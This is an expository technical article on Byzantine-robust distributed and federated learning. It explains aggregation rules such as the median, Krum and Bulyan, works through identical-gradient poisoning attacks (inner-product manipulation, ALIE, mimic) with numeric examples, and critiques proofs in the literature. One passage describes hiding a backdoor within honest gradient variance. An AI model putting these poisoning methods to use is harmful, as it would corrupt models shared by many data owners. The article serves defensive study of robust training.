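# Identical-gradient attacks and the evaluation of Byzantine-robust distributed learning

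## How does a server combine gradients when some workers may be malicious?

In distributed learning, many computers train one machine-learning model together. Each computer, or worker, processes a share of the data and sends its result to a central server, which merges the results and updates the model. This is faster than training on one machine and can leave private data with the people who own it, but the server cannot check the results it receives. A worker that has faulty hardware or is controlled by an attacker can send anything. Byzantine-robust distributed learning is the study of training methods that still work when some workers send arbitrary results. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in 1982 for computer systems with unreliable parts. Since 2017, researchers have proposed many robust ways of merging the workers' results,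 and many attacks on them. In one common family, the identical-gradient attacks, all the malicious workers send the same vector in a given round, and the damage it does depends on how the server merges the results.

### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers, the parameter vector x, and training lowers a loss F(x) that measures the model's errors. The gradient ∇F(x) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training steps the other way. In synchronous distributed stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, took as their setting, round t runs as follows:

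1. The server broadcasts the current parameters xₜ to all n workers.
2. Each honest worker i draws a random batch of training examples, computes the gradient vᵢ of the loss on that batch, and returns it.
3. The server waits for all the vectors, counting a missing one as zero, and turns them into a single vector Aggr(v₁, …, vₙ). The function Aggr is the aggregation rule.
4. The server takes the step xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · Aggr(v₁, …, vₙ), where γₜ is the learning rate.

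With no attackers about, the usual aggregation rule is the plain average.

Federated learning differs mainly in what the workers send to the server. The workers are phones, hospitals or banks that keep their data private. In the most common scheme, Federated Averaging, each worker trains the model locally for a while and sends back the resulting change in the parameters instead of a single gradient. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing robust training, supports both schemes with the same aggregation rules, since the server receives n vectors of length d either way. Security is a greater problem in federated learning because an outsider can easily reprogram the devices of ordinary data owners, as Chen, Su and Xu (2017) pointed out in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*.

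### What the attackers may do

Of the n workers, f are Byzantine and h = n − f are honest. Byzantine workers may collude, and each may send any vector in place of its true gradient. Chen and colleagues also let the attacker control a different set of machines in each round. The server is honest and knows f, or an upper bound on it, but not which workers are Byzantine.

Most of the theory also assumes an omniscient attacker, one that knows the data and the aggregation rule and sees every honest gradient before choosing what to send. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, add that this attacker cannot alter the server, impersonate an honest worker or delay messages, and can act only through the f vectors it sends. Few real attackers would see this much, but a defence that holds against an omniscient attacker also holds against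 weaker ones. An attack that needs omniscience might fail in practice, although El Mhamdi and colleagues note that an attacker with some data of its own can estimate the honest average without spying on anyone.

Robust training requires the attackers to be a minority. If half the workers send 1 and the other half send −1, the server cannot tell from these values which half is honest. No training method can succeed in general when f of the n workers are malicious and f ≥ n/2.

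A minority of one is already enough to ruin the plain average. Suppose the last worker wants the average to equal some vector U of its choosing. It sends

u = nU − (v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁),

and the average becomes (v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁ + u)/n = U. Take seven workers and a model with one parameter. Six honest workers send 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 11, whose average v̄ is 5. The attacker wants −5, so it sends 7 × (−5) − 30 = −65, and gets it. Blanchard and colleagues proved the same for every weighted sum with non-zero weights, so a robust rule has to be non-linear.

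### The aggregation rules

**Coordinate-wise median.** The server takes the ordinary median of the n received values separately in each coordinate k:

[Aggr]ₖ = median([v₁]ₖ, …, [vₙ]ₖ).

On the seven numbers above the output is 4, and it would still be 4 if the attacker sent minus a billion.

**Trimmed mean.** In each coordinate, the server drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed this rule and the median for distributed training in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. They trim a fraction β at each end; here β = f/n. With f = 1, the server drops −65 and 11 and returns 19/5 = 3.8. This removes the attacker's value, −65, but also the honest value 11, so the result is below the honest mean of 5.

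*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) introduces a variant called the mean around the median, which averages the n − f values closest to the median in each coordinate. On the example, it leaves out only −65 and returns exactly 5. A false value close to the honest ones does more harm to this rule than an extreme one. If the attacker had sent 0 instead, the value farthest from the median would have been the honest 11, and the output would have been 19/6, about 3.2.

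**Geometric median.** This rule treats each vector as a whole and returns the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

Aggr = the y that minimises ‖y − v₁‖ + … + ‖y − vₙ‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. With squared distances the answer would be the plain average, as Chen and colleagues remark, and all the robustness comes from leaving out the square. Let three honest workers send (1, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 3), and one attacker (2, −98). The average is (2, −22.75). The geometric median is (2, 2), because from there the four vectors lie in exactly opposing directions, two against two, and only the directions matter. Moving the attacker's vector ten times farther down changes nothing.

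The medoid is similar to the geometric median but takes less computation. It is the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others. El Mhamdi and colleagues call the medoid "GeoMed", but Xie and colleagues use that name for the geometric median, so results reported for "GeoMed" could refer to either one.

**Krum.** Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced, also returns one of the received vectors. An obvious choice would be the vector with the smallest summed squared distance to all the others, but two colluding attackers can defeat that: one sends a remote vector that drags the centre of the whole group away, and the other sends that centre. Krum therefore ignores remote vectors. It gives each vector the score

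s(i) = the sum of ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 vectors vⱼ nearest to vᵢ,

and outputs the vector with the lowest score. The rule needs n ≥ 2f + 3. In the running example each score covers four neighbours. The value 4 has 5, 2, 1 and 7 nearby, so its score is 1 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 23. The value 5 scores 30, 2 scores 39, and −65 scores 18,506. Krum returns 4.

The size of the neighbourhood can change which gradient the server returns. Some later analyses use one more neighbour, which gives 5 a lower score than 4 (66 against 72), so the server would return 5 instead.

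In **Multi-Krum**, the server averages the m vectors with the lowest Krum scores. In the example, this gives (4 + 5 + 2)/3 ≈ 3.7 with m = 3, and the honest average, 5, with m = n − f = 6. The original proposal re-ran Krum after removing each selected vector and left the simpler version, which scores the vectors only once, as an open problem. Practitioners came to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum anyway. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues gave what they describe as the first proof that the simpler version is robust.

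**Bulyan.** El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan because, in a model with very many parameters, a vector can be close to the others in overall distance and still be wildly wrong in a single coordinate. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3 and works in two stages. First, the server repeatedly applies another rule, such as Krum or the medoid, and moves the vector it chooses into a selected set, until the set holds n − 2f vectors. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. With the medoid as the inner rule, the first stage selects 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 from the seven numbers. The second stage averages the three values closest to the median, 4, which are 2, 4 and 5, and returns about 3.7.

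### Why honest gradients differ

If all honest workers sent the same vector, the server could return the one sent by the majority, but their vectors differ for two reasons.

Honest gradients differ partly because of sampling noise. Each worker computes its gradient on a random batch, so vᵢ scatters around the true gradient even when all workers draw from the same data. The standard deviation of this noise falls only with the square root of the batch size. Averaging many honest gradients also reduces the noise, but rules such as Krum lose this benefit because they output a single worker's vector with all of its noise.

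The other is heterogeneity, meaning that the workers' data differ. A hospital that treats children and one that treats the elderly will compute different gradients however much data each uses. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard measure of heterogeneity, a number G² that caps the average squared distance between each honest worker's full gradient and the honest average. Heterogeneity does not fade as training succeeds. For example, suppose one worker has the loss ½(x − 1)² and another has ½(x + 1)². The best shared model is x = 0, where the two gradients are −1 and +1, which cancel even though neither is small.

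Many attacks exploit this spread. Some send values far outside it, which can push a median to the edge of the honest range. Others send a vector that lies inside it and passes for an honest one, and those are hard to filter out. A server that rejects everything unusual will also reject honest workers with unusual data, and one that tolerates them has to tolerate an attacker who stays within the same range. (Some defences, such as worker momentum, work by narrowing the spread before the server aggregates.)

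### Two kinds of guarantee

Theorists have mostly promised that the aggregate stays close to the honest average. In the form that Allouah and colleagues gave it, a rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

‖Aggr − v̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (the average of ‖vᵢ − v̄_S‖² over i in S),

where v̄_S is the average of S. The condition covers every possible S because the server does not know which set is the honest one. For the real honest set, v̄_S is v̄. The permitted error is thus a multiple of the honest variance, and κ is the multiple.

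No rule can make κ arbitrarily small. Suppose n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. If the zeros are the honest ones, they agree perfectly and the rule must return 0. But the honest set might equally consist of the f ones and n − 2f of the zeros. Its average is then f/(n − f) and its variance f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², and the output of 0 is off by a squared distance of exactly f/(n − 2f) variances. So κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule. The proven upper limits sit well above that floor. For 25 workers of whom 5 are Byzantine, the formulas of Allouah and colleagues (for the trimmed mean and geometric median) and of Bareilles and colleagues (for Krum and Multi-Krum) give:

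| Rule | Upper bound on κ | Value at n = 25, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 2.7 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | (n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))² | 4.4 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.1 |
| Krum | (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f) | 7.8 |
| Floor for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 |

These are upper bounds and may be loose. Still, at κ = 1 the aggregate may lie as far from v̄ as a typical honest gradient. Bareilles and colleagues show that the true coefficient in this setting is at least 1.5 for Krum and 1.3 for Multi-Krum.

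A distance guarantee does ensure a limited form of convergence. Allouah and colleagues prove that if workers use their full local data, then after T rounds the server can find a model where the squared length of the honest gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. The error that remains as T grows is zero when workers have identical data, because G is then zero, but with heterogeneous data no algorithm can reduce it below the order of (f/n)G².

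The other kind of guarantee concerns direction. For a small step, the loss changes by about −γ⟨∇F(x), Aggr⟩, where ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, positive when two vectors point broadly the same way and negative when they point apart. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, therefore proposed that a robust rule should satisfy

⟨∇F(x), E[Aggr]⟩ ≥ 0,

with E the average over the random batches, so that the loss at least does not rise in expectation. This is a low bar in one respect. A server that always outputs zero clears it and learns nothing.

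A guarantee that the aggregate lies within distance r of the true gradient ∇F(x) ensures a downhill step if and only if r < ‖∇F(x)‖. Suppose r = 0.5. Early in training, the gradient is (1, 0). Every vector within 0.5 of it has a first coordinate of at least 0.5, so every permitted step goes downhill. Later, the gradient has shrunk to (0.2, 0), but the workers' noise has stayed the same, and so has r. The attackers may now be able to steer the aggregate to (−0.2, 0.1). This is only 0.41 from the true gradient, which is within the guarantee, but its inner product with the gradient is −0.04, so the step goes uphill.

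A toy example from Xie and colleagues shows the median, a real aggregation rule, failing this way. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1. An honest worker sent that value, and it is about 1.2 standard deviations from the honest average, measured over the honest values, but it has the wrong sign.

None of this contradicts the earlier theorems, as Xie and colleagues say. The original analysis of Krum required a positive inner product, but proved it only where the gradient is long compared with the noise. At n = 25 and f = 5, its formula requires ‖∇F(x)‖ to be more than about 11 times the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one. Below that length, Blanchard and colleagues wrote, Byzantine workers may exploit the noise to bias the server's choice. Successful training always reaches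 this point, because the gradient shrinks towards zero and the noise from random batches generally does not.

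## What do the attackers send?

In most identical-gradient attacks, the vector u that all f attackers send is the honest average v̄, moved some way in a chosen direction:

u = v̄ + ζa.

The vector a gives the direction of the move, and the attack factor ζ (zeta) gives its size. In Fall of Empires, a is −v̄, so u moves back towards zero and, if ζ is more than 1, past it. In A Little Is Enough (ALIE; Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), a is −σ, where σ lists the standard deviation of the honest gradients in each coordinate. Rachid Guerraoui, a co-author of Krum and Bulyan, and his colleagues write both attacks in this form. The original papers use other conventions, which are easy to mix up.

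Suppose five workers are training a model with two parameters. Three are honest and send (3, 1), (4, −1) and (5, 3). Their average v̄ is (4, 1) and their standard deviations σ, calculated with the usual sample divisor h − 1, are (1, 2). The other two workers are Byzantine. If they had followed the protocol, they would have sent (3, 2) and (6, −1).

### Fall of Empires

The attack of Xie and colleagues, also called inner-product manipulation (IPM), multiplies the honest average by a negative number:

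u = −εv̄ = −(ε/h) · (v₁ + … + v_h).

In the example, ε = 0.1 gives (−0.4, −0.1) and ε = 10 gives (−40, −10). Both vectors point directly against v̄ and differ only in length, but a long vector works best against the median and a short one against Krum. Xie and colleagues tested both long and short vectors with 25 workers. They used 12 attackers against the median, with ε = 10, 0.1, 0 and −10, and 11 attackers against Krum, with ε = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10. At ε = 0 the attackers all send the zero vector, and at ε = −10 they send ten times the honest average, in the correct direction.

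Blanchard and colleagues had already tested Krum against attackers who sent the opposite of the gradient, greatly scaled up, and Krum withstood them. Xie and colleagues point out that this attack is much like their own with a large ε. For Krum, they added the attack with a small ε.

The conventions are related by ε = ζ − 1, because substituting a = −v̄ into the common form gives u = (1 − ζ)v̄. The ζ = 1.1 in papers by Guerraoui and colleagues is therefore the same attack as ε = 0.1. If someone copies 0.1 into code that expects ζ, the attackers will send 0.9v̄, which is almost what an honest worker would send, and nearly any defence will pass.

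The 2019 preprint of *Fall of Empires* could mislead readers in a similar way. A remark after its theorem on Krum, on how to build the attack in practice, gives the vector as (ε/h) · (v₁ + … + v_h), omitting the minus sign that appears in both the theorem and the experiments. An attacker who followed the remark literally would send a short vector in the right direction, which might slow training but would not reverse it.

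The attackers do not always need to send the same vector. To defeat the median, they only need to send values beyond all the honest ones, on the side opposite to the sign of the true gradient. The theorem on Krum, however, requires the attackers' vectors to be identical.

### Sign flipping

Researchers use the name "sign flipping" for at least two attacks. In one, each attacker computes its own gradient and negates it. The two attackers in the example would send (−3, −2) and (−6, 1), which differ because the workers drew different batches. In the other, all the attackers send the negated honest average, here (−4, −1). This second version is an identical-gradient attack, equivalent to IPM with ε = 1, or ζ = 2. A result reported for "sign flipping" is therefore evidence about repeated vectors only if the attackers sent the negated honest average.

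Some versions also multiply the negated vector by a constant, making the overall factor −4, for example, instead of −1. In decentralised training, where workers exchange models with each other without a server, attackers often negate the model instead of the gradient. Suppose the current parameters are (10, 10), the gradient is (4, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. An honest worker arrives at (9.6, 9.9). A worker that negates its gradient arrives at (10.4, 10.1), a small step in the wrong direction. A worker that negates its updated model sends (−9.6, −9.9), which is far from any honest model and should be much easier to filter out.

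Label flipping is a different attack with a similar name. Yin and colleagues tested the median against workers that swapped each digit label ℓ for 9 − ℓ and computed their gradients correctly on the wrong labels. Xie and colleagues think these gradients very likely fall on both sides of the honest workers' gradients in each coordinate, which would explain why the median withstood the attack.

### A Little Is Enough

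Fall of Empires reverses the gradient outright. ALIE shifts it by an amount that could pass for ordinary variation between honest workers. In each coordinate k, the attackers send

[u]ₖ = [v̄]ₖ − z[σ]ₖ,

where z plays the part of ζ. With z = 1, the example gives (4 − 1, 1 − 2) = (3, −1). An honest worker did send a 3 in the first coordinate, and another sent a −1 in the second, although none sent the two together.

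This vector still points broadly the right way, since its inner product with v̄ is 3 × 4 + (−1) × 1 = 11, which is positive. The direction −σ does not depend on the direction of the gradient. All its entries are negative or zero, so it works against training in the coordinates where v̄ is positive and pushes further along the honest direction where v̄ is negative. The attackers' shift does damage because it has the same sign every round, whereas honest noise varies in sign and largely cancels.

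Baruch and colleagues themselves write the attack with a plus sign, as the mean plus z standard deviations. The reason is that the workers in their description send updated parameters instead of gradients. A worker that starts from x and takes one step with learning rate γ sends x − γvᵢ. Over the honest workers, these vectors have mean x − γv̄ and standard deviation γσ. Adding z standard deviations gives

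x − γv̄ + zγσ = x − γ(v̄ − zσ),

so a plus on the parameters is a minus on the gradients. Either sign would pass equally well if honest values are spread symmetrically about their mean, as Baruch and colleagues assume.

How large must the shift be to do any harm? Baruch and colleagues measured this by having every worker shift its parameters by z standard deviations, with a server that took the plain average. They used two standard image-recognition datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and recorded the best accuracy the model reached:

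| Shift z | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

A shift of half a standard deviation is enough to halve the accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. The authors attribute this to workers disagreeing more on a harder task, which makes σ larger and gives the attackers more room. But no honest worker dilutes the shift in this test, so it measures the effect of the full shift. How much of the shift gets through in an actual attack depends on the aggregation rule.

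Attackers can also use the same margin to hide a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer they chose whenever an image carries a certain pattern. They start from the average parameters and train on images with the backdoor, with a penalty on the square of each parameter's change, measured in units of zσ. They then limit each parameter's change to z standard deviations. As before, they all send the same result, but the direction a now comes from training. Baruch and colleagues set z to only 0.2 for this attack so that the model would stay accurate on ordinary images.

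### How large can z be?

The attackers want the largest z at which their value is still likely to be the median. For n = 50 workers and f = 24 attackers, the preprint of Baruch and colleagues calculates it as follows:

1. A majority of 50 is 26. The attackers have 24 votes, so they need s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f = 26 − 24 = 2 honest workers whose values lie even further out than theirs. Their own value is then in the middle of the sorted list.
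2. The share of workers that need not lie further out is (n − s)/n = 48/50 = 0.96.
3. Let Φ(z) be the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. A standard table gives z = 1.75 as the largest value with Φ(z) < 0.96.
4. All 24 attackers send the mean shifted by 1.75 standard deviations in every coordinate.

A larger group allows a larger shift. With 49 attackers among 100 workers, s is still 2, but the share rises to 0.98 and z rises to 2.05. This is because a larger sample has more honest values far out in the tail.

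Step 2 looks wrong. It divides by all 50 workers, but only the 26 honest ones can lie beyond the attackers' value. Four per cent of 26 is about one worker, and the attackers need two. In the reviews that NeurIPS published for *A Little Is Enough* (2019), the conference version of the paper, one reviewer found the optimisation step unclear and suggested the condition Φ(z) ≤ (h − s)/h, which counts only honest workers. This condition gives 24/26 ≈ 0.923 and a z of about 1.43 instead of 1.75.

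The difference considerably changes how often the attackers' value u is the median of the 50 values in a given coordinate, which happens when at least two of the 26 honest values lie beyond u. If the honest values are independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation the attackers know exactly, the chance of this is about 28% at z = 1.75 and about 60% at z = 1.43. Baruch and colleagues say that the attackers' value will be the median "with high probability", which is too strong for either number. The attack loses little when u is not the median, though. If only one honest value lies beyond u, the median is halfway between u and the closest honest value on the other side of u. If none does, the median is the average of the two most extreme honest values on the attackers' side.

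The preprint's experiments do not use the value its formula gives. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, s = 14 and the formula gives a z of about 0.6 (or 0.36 with the reviewer's condition), but Baruch and colleagues used 1.5 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. They explain 1.5 as the 1.75 from the 50-worker example, reduced to allow for errors in estimating the mean and standard deviation. A z of 1.5 is easier to defend for Bulyan than for the trimmed mean, because Bulyan's first stage keeps 27 of the 51 vectors, and if all 12 malicious ones are among them, the preprint's formula gives about 1.45. For the other rules, z = 1.5 is just a value that Baruch and colleagues tried, and the argument about the median does not justify it.

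### Mimic

In the mimic attack, also called the sample-duplicating attack, all the attackers copy one honest worker j:

u = vⱼ.

This fits the common form too, with a = vⱼ − v̄ and ζ = 1. If the attackers in the example copy the first honest worker, both send (3, 1).

Since u is a genuine gradient, a server that examines one vector at a time cannot reject it without also rejecting worker j's. The attack gives that worker's data too much influence. With 20 honest workers and 5 attackers, a plain average would give worker j's gradient a weight of 6/25, or 24%, instead of the 5% it would have among the honest workers alone. If all the workers draw from the same data, this mainly adds noise, because vⱼ is correct on average. If their data differ and the attackers copy the same worker every round, training drifts towards a model that fits that worker's data.

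### What the attackers must know

The table shows what the two attackers in the example would send under each attack and what they would need to know to send it.

| Attack | Vector | Sent by the two attackers | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of Empires, ε = 0.1 | −0.1v̄ | (−0.4, −0.1) from both | Honest average |
| Fall of Empires, ε = 10 | −10v̄ | (−40, −10) from both | Honest average |
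| Sign flipping, shared | −v̄ | (−4, −1) from both | Honest average |
| Sign flipping, separate | Own gradient, negated | (−3, −2) and (−6, 1) | Nothing about other workers |
| ALIE, z = 1 | v̄ − σ | (3, −1) from both | Honest average and standard deviations |
| ALIE, z = 1, estimated | The same, from the attackers' own gradients | (2.4, −1.6) from both | Each other's gradients |
| Mimic | v₁ | (3, 1) from both | One honest gradient |

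The attacks in the table all need much less information than the theory allows. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), for instance, lets each malicious vector depend on everything that every worker has sent, in the current round and all earlier ones. The attacks in the table use nothing from earlier rounds, and most use only an average or a standard deviation from the current one.

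If the attackers have to estimate v̄ from their own data, an error in the estimate matters little in Fall of Empires as long as u still points against the gradient. Knowing the server's aggregation rule helps them choose ε. In their proof for Krum, Xie and colleagues let the attackers see the smallest distance between any two honest gradients and choose ε so that the length of u is at most that distance. In the example, the smallest distance is √5 and the length of v̄ is √17, so ε could be at most 0.54. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues fix ε in advance.

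Baruch and colleagues present ALIE as an attack that doesn't require seeing the honest workers' vectors. Their algorithm takes only n, f and the corrupted workers' own vectors as input, and computes the mean and standard deviation from those vectors. The two attackers in the example would get a mean of (4.5, 0.5) and standard deviations of about (2.1, 2.1), so they would send (2.4, −1.6) instead of (3, −1). Two vectors are a poor sample, but with 12 attackers the estimated mean would typically be off by σ/√12, or about 0.29 standard deviations in each coordinate, which is tolerable when the shift is 1 or 1.5 standard deviations. A lone attacker would have to compute gradients on several batches of its own data to estimate σ.

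The estimate also depends on the attackers having the same kind of data as the other workers. Baruch and colleagues assume this, and say that the attackers must control a "representative portion" of the workers. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how large that portion was, and complained that the paper did not say whether the 12 attackers in its experiments were omniscient. If they were, the experiments would not support the claim that the attack works without spying. Heterogeneous data makes the problem worse, because the attackers' own gradients could have the wrong centre and spread, and a shift meant to look ordinary might stand out.

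## What do identical gradients do to averages, medians and trimmed means?

The plain average, the median and the trimmed mean all treat each coordinate separately. In each coordinate, an identical-gradient attack places f equal numbers among h honest ones, and the damage depends on how far these move the output.

### The plain average

In Fall of Empires, the honest gradients add up to hv̄ and the attackers' vectors add up to −fεv̄, so the server computes

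(hv̄ − fεv̄)/n = (h − fε)v̄/n.

This is always a multiple of the honest average, and the multiple is negative only if ε is more than h/f. With 25 workers, that threshold is 13/12, or about 1.08, for 12 attackers and 20/5 = 4 for 5 attackers. If the attackers send −10v̄, ε is above both thresholds and the server steps uphill, by 4.28 times the honest average with 12 attackers and 1.2 times with 5. If they send −0.1v̄, they only shorten the step, to 47% of its proper length with 12 attackers and 78% with 5.

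A shorter step does fairly little harm, because the sampling noise in v̄ shrinks by the same factor as the useful part, and the server could undo the attack by raising the learning rate. For example, if 12 of 25 workers send −v̄, the step shrinks to 4% of v̄, and a learning rate 25 times higher would restore it exactly. If each of the 12 attackers negates its own gradient instead, the expected step is still 4% of the true gradient, but the attackers' noise no longer cancels the honest workers' noise, and the noise in the average is about 18 times larger. Attackers who flip signs therefore do more harm to the plain average by sending different vectors than by sending identical ones.

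Sending identical vectors gives attackers no advantage when the server averages gradients, because only the sum of their vectors affects the average. Twelve workers sending u have the same effect as one worker sending 12u and eleven sending zero.

The average dilutes ALIE in the same way. If f workers send v̄ − zσ, the output is

v̄ − (f/n)zσ.

When 24% of the workers shift their gradients by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only about a quarter of that shift, or 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36 standard deviations in each coordinate. This is still more than twice the random error in the average of 39 honest gradients, which is about 0.16 standard deviations.

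### The median

Suppose three honest workers send −1, 2 and 5 in some coordinate, and two attackers both send u. If u is anywhere between −1 and 5, the median is u. If u is below −1, the median is −1, and if u is above 5, the median is 5.

The same is true whenever n = 2f + 1, the largest possible minority of attackers. In the sorted list, the f copies of u form an unbroken block, which covers the middle position as long as at least one honest value lies on each side. The attackers can therefore set the median to any value in the honest range. They can reverse its sign if even one honest worker's value has the wrong sign.

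Fewer attackers can move the median less. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, they can set it anywhere between the 8th and the 13th smallest of the 20 honest values. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, these limits lie on average about 0.31 standard deviations below and above the mean. With 12 attackers, the limits are the smallest and largest of 13 honest values, which lie on average 1.67 standard deviations from the mean.

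### When does the median point the wrong way?

Theorem 1 in the 2019 preprint of Xie and colleagues is about this worst case, n − 2f = 1. It assumes that all honest gradients have the same expectation g, and that their variance in each coordinate is at least σ². If every coordinate of g satisfies

|gₖ| < σ/√(h − 1),

then, according to the theorem, the attackers can choose vectors for which ⟨g, E[median]⟩ < 0, so that the expected step goes uphill. The proof has four steps:

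1. The median works on each coordinate separately, so it is enough to consider a single coordinate. Suppose g is positive there. (The negative case is a mirror image.)
2. The attackers all send values lower than every honest value. They fill the first f places in the sorted list, so the middle place, number f + 1, goes to the smallest honest value.
3. The smallest of h honest values is, on average, at most g − σ/√(h − 1). For this step, Xie and colleagues cite a 1971 paper by Hawkins on order statistics (the values in a sample, sorted by size).
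4. By the condition on g, this bound is negative, and so is the expected median.

Step 3 is wrong as stated. Suppose there are three workers, one of them Byzantine, and each honest worker independently sends 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. Then g = 0.1 and σ = 0.3. Since h − 1 = 1, the condition is 0.1 < 0.3, which holds. The theorem therefore implies that some attack makes the expected median negative, and step 3 implies that this median is at most −0.2. But the median of the three values always lies between the two honest values, which are never negative. The lowest expected median the attacker can achieve is 0.01, the probability that both honest workers send 1.

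The error comes from confusing two standard deviations. For any h numbers with mean v̄ and minimum m, it is true that

m ≤ v̄ − s/√(h − 1),

where s is the standard deviation of those particular numbers, calculated with the divisor h. To see why, write dᵢ = vᵢ − m for the distance of each number above the minimum. The average of these distances is d̄ = v̄ − m. None of them is negative, so the sum of their squares is at most the square of their sum, (hd̄)². Hence

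s² = (d₁² + … + d_h²)/h − d̄² ≤ hd̄² − d̄² = (h − 1)d̄²,

and taking square roots gives the inequality. Averaged over many rounds, the inequality contains the expected value of s, which is always smaller than σ and can be much smaller if the noise consists of rare large values. In the example, the two honest values are usually both 0, so s is usually 0, and its expected value is only 0.09.

The theorem becomes correct if E[s] replaces σ. The condition in the example is then 0.1 < 0.09, which is false, so the theorem no longer applies there. The corrected bound on the expected median is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, which is exactly what the attacker can achieve.

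The theorem can also be repaired with an assumption about the shape of the noise. The noise has to be free of rare extreme values as well as symmetric. Suppose two of five workers are attackers, the true gradient is 0.05, and each honest worker's noise is −1 or +1 with probability 0.01 each and otherwise 0. This noise is symmetric and the original condition holds, because σ/√2 = 0.1, but the smallest honest value averages about +0.02. For normally distributed gradients, the original condition is sufficient when there are at least three honest workers.

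With normal noise, the attack works for much larger values of |gₖ| than the theorem's condition covers. For 13 honest workers, that condition requires |gₖ| to be less than 0.29σ. But the smallest of 13 normal values is on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attackers can reverse the sign of the expected median whenever |gₖ| is less than 1.67σ. Even when |gₖ| equals σ, at least one of the 13 honest values has the wrong sign in about 89% of rounds.

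The reversed step can also be much longer than the honest one. If gₖ is 0.1σ, attackers who send a very negative value lower the median to about 0.1σ − 1.67σ = −1.57σ on average, almost 16 times the size of the true coordinate. Making that value a thousand times more negative doesn't lower the median any further.

The practical warning that Xie and colleagues draw from the theorem still holds after the correction. The gradient shrinks during training and the noise does not, so successful training eventually meets the corrected condition too. In the abstract of the version published in the proceedings of UAI, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, Xie and colleagues claim only that the attacks can break the median and Krum, and this is right for the median.

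### The median on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues ran their 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, using a network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Each worker computed its gradient on a batch of 50 images. The researchers first trained the model normally for a while, so that it had some accuracy for the attack to reduce. Then, in every round, they replaced 12 of the 25 gradients, chosen at random, with −εv̄. They averaged the results over ten runs.

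The table compares these results with the vectors the formulas above predict. The median column is for a coordinate where the honest gradients fall on both sides of zero.

| ε | Plain average | Median | Result with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.28v̄ | −10v̄, or the most extreme honest value on that side if it is nearer to zero | Training failed |
| 0.1 | 0.47v̄ | About −0.1v̄ | Training failed |
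| 0 | 0.52v̄ | 0 | Training stopped making progress |
| −10 | 5.32v̄ | 10v̄, or the most extreme honest value on that side if it is nearer to zero | Training continued |

The result for ε = 0 surprised Xie and colleagues, who suggest that a small ε may increase the variance of SGD. A simpler explanation is that when 12 of 25 workers send zero, the median is exactly zero in every coordinate where the honest workers' gradients differ in sign. With batches of only 50 images, the signs probably differ in most coordinates once the model has made some progress, so the server hardly updates the model.

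Xie and colleagues count the result for ε = −10 as a successful defence. But with this ε, the attackers push the median in the direction of the honest workers' gradients. If the median had failed here, it would have been because the steps were too long.

According to the formulas, the plain average would have done better than the median against the two smallest attacks. It still moves in the right direction at about half speed, while the median goes backwards at ε = 0.1 and stands still at ε = 0. Xie and colleagues did not test this, because they trained with the plain average only as a baseline without attackers. At ε = 10, the plain average also goes backwards, and there is no limit to how far attackers can push it.

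All these results are for the largest possible minority of attackers. They show that the median can fail when fewer than half the workers are attackers, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against 5 attackers in 25, who can move it only about a fifth as far if the noise is normal.

### The trimmed mean

*ByzFL*, the testing library of González and colleagues, includes a small example of an attack on the trimmed mean. Three honest workers send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and one attacker sends the negated honest average, (−4, −5, −6). In the first coordinate, the server sorts the values as −4, 1, 4, 7, drops the lowest and the highest, and averages 1 and 4. It does the same for the other coordinates, and the output is (2.5, 3.5, 4.5).

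The honest average is (4, 5, 6), so the attack has made the step shorter without reversing it. The plain average would have given (2, 2.5, 3), which is shorter still. Although the server discarded the attacker's vector completely, the output is 1.5 too low in every coordinate because the server also discarded the largest honest value and kept the smallest.

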